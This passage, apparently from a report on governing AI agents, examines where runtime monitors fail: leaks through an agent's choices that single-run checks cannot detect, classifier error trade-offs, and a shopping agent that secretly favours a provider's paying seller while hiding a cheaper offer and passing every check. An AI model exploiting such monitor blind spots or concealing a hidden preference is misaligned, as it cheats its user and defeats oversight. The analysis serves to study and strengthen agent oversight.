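D is the information that the user allows to influence the answer, in this case only the times when she is free. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule, because each run complies when viewed alone. The proof applies however capable the monitor is, so using a better model as the reviewer wouldn't help.

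Nine language models were also tested as reviewers on 30 examples. Given one action at a time, eight never blocked the leak. The ninth blocked it in 3 examples but also blocked 1 of 30 harmless ones. Given both runs, eight models detected the leak every time and one detected it in 17 examples.

Label systems such as FIDES enforce a stricter rule instead, which leads to label creep. FIDES still doesn't cover leaks through an agent's choice of action. Pandey and colleagues conclude that none of the six existing designs they examined would catch the scheduling leak without false alarms.

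They suggest either accepting false alarms, auditing the agent with invented calendars, or comparing runs while it works. Their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leaks in 80 scheduling trials, so the true leak rate was probably below 3.7%. The first analysis had reported a leak, but only because of a difference in wording unrelated to the times offered.

Withholding the reasons from the component that writes the offer, much as AirGapAgent withholds data, would prevent the leak. But the component could then not use those reasons to help the user, for example by leaving an hour free after a difficult interview.

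### Facts the monitor can't observe

A rule can be a safety property and still depend on information the monitor lacks, such as what the user meant. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, discuss an agent that may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 the next morning. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the postal service has been unreliable lately, the more expensive choice is reasonable. A monitor that checks only the price would approve the $95 carrier whether the agent had considered reliability or merely picked the first result.

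In another reported case, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A price cap would have prevented this, but few people would think to set one for eggs, and the right limit might change during an outbreak of bird flu.

Formal verification can prove that a set of rules has a property the user has stated. *Tether* (2026) describes a system in which a language model tries either to prove the property in Lean, a proof checker, or to find a sequence of actions that violates it. The policy in its experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, so a person could easily overlook an error. But the proof doesn't reveal whether the user forgot to state a property or stated the wrong one. Asking the user about specific actions can fill some of these gaps.

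In other cases the monitor has access to the relevant fact, but code can't recognise it reliably. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Code can check the recipient, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information takes a model, which misses some private messages and blocks some harmless ones.

Suppose an agent sends 50 messages a day, two of which contain private data that it shouldn't send. If the model checking the messages misses 5% of the private ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones, it lets a private message through about once every ten days and blocks about five harmless messages a day. A stricter setting lets fewer private messages through but blocks more harmless ones. Ray shows that any given information allows a best possible trade-off between the two errors, and that adding more models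 that use the same information can't improve on it. Better information can improve the trade-off, such as a label showing that a sentence came from a medical letter.

### Principles without a clear rule

A monitor that could observe everything would still need a rule to apply. Koch rated fair supplier ranking a poor candidate for enforcement at run time and warns that turning a broad requirement into a control can narrow it into a misleading rule of thumb. Care is easy to narrow this way. A designer might require an agent to compare at least three offers before buying anything. The agent could comply by comparing three bad offers, and it would have to compare prices needlessly when its user wants the same coffee as last month.

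Tests can measure how competently an agent handles a sample of tasks, which is probably the best evidence of care a user can get. They don't show whether it handled today's task well. The law can compensate people for carelessness afterwards. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent who spends $150 with authority for only $100 may have to pay the extra $50. A program has no money and can't fear a penalty, so the duty has to fall on a person or a company.

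Honesty toward third parties is hard to enforce for a similar reason. Under agency law, a human agent who doesn't reveal that they are acting for someone else can become personally liable for the contract. Code can add a notice to an agent's first message identifying the agent as software acting for a particular person. With such a notice, the keyboard buyer would have known he was dealing with Muse, but he would still have had no reason to doubt the message "Yep, I'm here!"

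Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to cover much of the need for disclosure, because sellers already verify who is paying. These systems don't cover dealings that happen before payment or without it. For example, some bots reserve restaurant tables and resell the reservations, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant may not know whom to hold responsible. Riedl and Desai propose that training models to be honest include training them to disclose whom they represent. This would cover more situations than a fixed notice, but it wouldn't guarantee disclosure.

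Fair dealing is even less clear. If an agent selling a keyboard claims to have another offer of $100, a monitor could check the log for that offer. It is much harder to write a rule about what the agent should disclose without being asked, such as a key that sometimes sticks. Customs differ between a shop and a private sale, and the law may require less than most buyers expect. The user also has little reason to write a strict rule, since she gains from a higher price.

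### A shopping agent with a secret preference

Loyalty adds a problem that no amount of precision would solve. Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model, one for $425 and the other for $450. The agent's provider has a deal with the second seller and has secretly instructed the agent to prefer it. The agent buys the phonograph for $450 and doesn't mention the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai use cases like this to show what current AI training leaves out. Each of the controls from earlier sections would approve the purchase:

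| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending limit | $450 is under $500 |
| Permissions | The agent may search shops and make one purchase |
| Integrity labels | No untrusted text influenced the choice, because the instruction came from the provider |
| Payment mandate | The product, total and date all match |
| User's approval | The screen shows the correct product, seller and price, so she agrees |
| Log | Every recorded action is accurate |

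All the checks worked correctly. The agent bought what the user asked for, and the disloyalty is in its reason for choosing that seller. Without the deal, it would have chosen the other one. Loyalty therefore requires a comparison between runs, much like the scheduling example:

```
choice(request, offers, deal)  =  choice(request, offers, no deal)
```

The provider could make this comparison, because it can run the agent with and without the instruction. But the provider wrote the instruction and earns money from it. If the provider also runs the monitor, the user has to rely on the provider to report itself.

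The instruction works because developers train models to give a provider's instructions priority over a user's. According to Riedl and Desai, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions this way. The ranking is useful because it lets a provider forbid misuse. In one of the Spec's examples, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the company's own. This is reasonable when the assistant represents a seller, but not when it represents the buyer.

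If the user required her agent to buy the cheapest offer, the rule would work for identical products as long as software outside the provider's control collected the prices. But if the agent decides which shops to search, it may never retrieve the $425 offer. Most purchases also involve differences in quality, delivery and returns, so the more expensive product may be the better choice. GAAP treats the provider as a possible adversary only in protecting the user's data, and an agent can make a biased choice without disclosing anything private.

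An agent can also favour a seller without any secret instruction. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) explains how a shopping platform could learn by trial and error that listing the highest bidders first brings in more money. This works because agents tend to favour what they read first, but the platform's staff don't need to know that.

In a simulated shop in *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6-Sol chose the best product in 100% of purchases without sponsored placement and 63.3% with it. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot increased its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts, even though the shop labelled the slot as sponsored.

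An agent can also be disloyal without a profit motive. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that chooses the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training. Some users would welcome the choice, but the agent spent more of their money without asking.

### What can stand in for a loyalty check

Since a monitor can't verify loyalty, other measures have to make disloyalty less likely or easier to discover.

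Disclosure is the simplest approach. Erickson would have an AI adviser on small-business loans reveal, perhaps at the top of its message, that its provider has received money from payday lenders. The user would then know that a conflict exists, but not whether it affected the recommendation. To find out, she would have to compare the loans herself, which is the work she wanted the adviser to do.

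Disclosure also doesn't remove the influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate, balanced answer can still steer a person toward a purchase. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A persuasive chatbot got many more participants to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could keep the book or take a dollar, the experiments found no significant evidence that those persuaded by the chatbot valued their books less, so steering can evidently work even when it is hard to show that it left anyone worse off.

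A provider that is separate from the sellers and earns money only from its users' subscriptions has less reason to favour one shop over another. But its agent may still buy from platforms that rank products by what sellers pay, as in *CAVEAT*. The provider could also start accepting commissions later, after users had come to depend on the agent.

A statistical audit can detect a bias that is invisible in any one purchase. Suppose an auditor gives an agent two equally good offers 100 times, choosing at random each time which seller pays the provider a commission. A loyal agent should choose the paying seller about 50 times. If the agent does so 60 times, the evidence of bias is weak, because a result at least that far from 50 occurs by chance about 6% of the time. A result of 600 in 1,000 would almost never occur by chance. An individual who makes a few large purchases a year can't run such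 a test. An outside auditor would need to know which sellers pay, and the provider might recognise the auditor's accounts.

An audit alone can't always distinguish disloyalty from poor work, because even a clear bias may have an innocent cause. The user loses money either way. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, chose the cheapest seller on Amazon 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Nobody suggests that a secret deal explains why it didn't choose the cheapest seller in the other 30% of cases.

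Developers can also test for loyalty before release. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) lists several benchmarks from 2026, including PrincipalBench and SocialReasoning-Bench, which measure whether an agent stays loyal when it deals with other parties, and LoyalAgent-Bench, which includes misleading evidence. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, the adversary is the platform through which the agent acts. These tests can show that an agent resists outside pressure, but a provider can add a secret instruction after the agent passes.

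Riedl and Desai would train loyalty into models alongside helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This training could make a model more likely to refuse a secret instruction to favour a seller. But the company that trains the model may be the one with the conflict of interest.

### Fiduciary duties and their critics

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that correcting an AI system's behaviour leaves this conflict in place, because the company still faces it in every later decision. He would place duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on the developer, or on whoever controls how the system treats its users. Good faith means not changing the system for purposes that defeat users' reasonable expectations, and candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves. In his view, a company takes on these duties by designing an assistant that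 presents itself as acting for the user and encourages her to rely on it. Terms of service that deny these duties wouldn't necessarily cancel them.

A fiduciary breaches the duty of loyalty by making a decision under a conflict of interest, even if nobody suffers. Lange's example is a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she profits, which is a breach even if the venture succeeds. Under this rule, nobody in the phonograph example would have to prove that the deal changed the agent's choice. A regulator could instead examine the contract between the provider and the seller, which is much easier to interpret than a model's reasons.

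Lange requires a company to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must prevent the conflict from influencing its judgement, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the activity. A company can eliminate a sales commission by refusing it. Its interest in keeping people engaged is harder to deal with, because it may also train its system to increase engagement. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how the system treats users, with independent reviews and records of decisions. He accepts that this would work only if engineers found a way to keep engagement out of the training goal.

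Critics doubt that fiduciary duties suit large technology companies. Lange cites Khan and Pozen's objections to earlier proposals that would have covered digital platforms in general. They argue that the conflict of interest is built into the companies' business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at such a scale, and that calling a company a fiduciary could displace stronger measures. In response, Lange limits his proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and presents it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This answers the objection about displacing stronger measures better than the one about conflicts of interest, because the largest companies sell general-purpose assistants that people use for months, and the proposal would still cover those.

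The source of the duties is also disputed. Some legal scholars regard them as default contract terms, which the parties would have agreed on if they had discussed the matter. On that view, a provider could perhaps avoid them by stating different terms clearly enough.

Erickson argues that the companies that design and deploy a tool can owe a duty even if the tool can't, and that the duty is workable because lawyers and doctors already manage similar ones. But Lange notes that a financial adviser's commission is at least distinct from the advice, whereas a company's interest may have helped shape its commercial AI assistant's answers. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work as well for AI agents as for human professionals, since AI agents very quickly make decisions that people can't interpret.

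Companies might accept stricter duties voluntarily if this reduced their legal risk. Riedl and Desai cite eBay, which spent nearly $20 million a year on a programme that included detecting counterfeit goods, although no law required it. The programme helped eBay win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. A provider that could show it took no commissions might be in a similarly strong legal position.

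The case for fiduciary duties is strongest for secret deals, which leave contracts and payments that investigators can find, and weaker where the conflict of interest is in how a company trains its models. In both cases, the duties can be enforced only after a breach, and only if someone notices it. Hardly anyone would sue over $25, so enforcement would depend on regulators and auditors who can examine thousands of purchases together.

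### The ten principles compared

In the table, "enforceable" means that a monitor can guarantee the principle once someone has supplied the details, such as which permissions a task needs. "Partly enforceable" means that a monitor can guarantee only a narrower or stricter rule. "Not enforceable" means that the rules that code can check leave out the most important part of the principle. All the verdicts assume that the monitor covers every way the agent can act and has no errors in its code.

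| Principle | Main component | What it guarantees | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised action | Rules that code applies to every tool call | No call breaks the written rules | Whether the rules match what the user meant | Partly enforceable |
| Least privilege | Permissions and credentials for one task | A deceived agent has only the access it received for the task | Choosing permissions for vague requests | Enforceable |
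| Instructions only from the user | Integrity labels, and a planner that can't read untrusted text | Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan | Its influence on details and branches, and wrong labels | Partly enforceable |
| Confidentiality | Confidentiality labels, or withholding data from the agent | Labelled data doesn't go directly to anyone outside its list of readers | Leaks through choices, and norms that nobody has written down | Partly enforceable |
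| Consent | An approval screen that the agent can't control | Listed actions wait until the user approves their exact details | Whether she understands them, and commitments the agent makes in ordinary messages | Partly enforceable |
| Interruptibility | A stop control outside the model, and credentials the user can revoke | No new action starts once the monitor receives the order to stop | Completed actions and data already shared | Enforceable |
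| Accountability | Logs from the monitor, protected by a hash chain | Every action leaves a record, and later changes to it are detectable | Why the agent acted as it did | Enforceable |
| Honesty | Fixed notices, and training | People receive the notice | Whether the agent's other statements are true | Not enforceable |
| Care | Tests, and legal duties on the provider | Nothing about an individual task | Poor work that breaks no rule | Not enforceable |
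| Loyalty | Audits, separation from sellers, and legal duties on the provider | Nothing about an individual choice | Secret preferences and the influence of paid rankings | Not enforceable |
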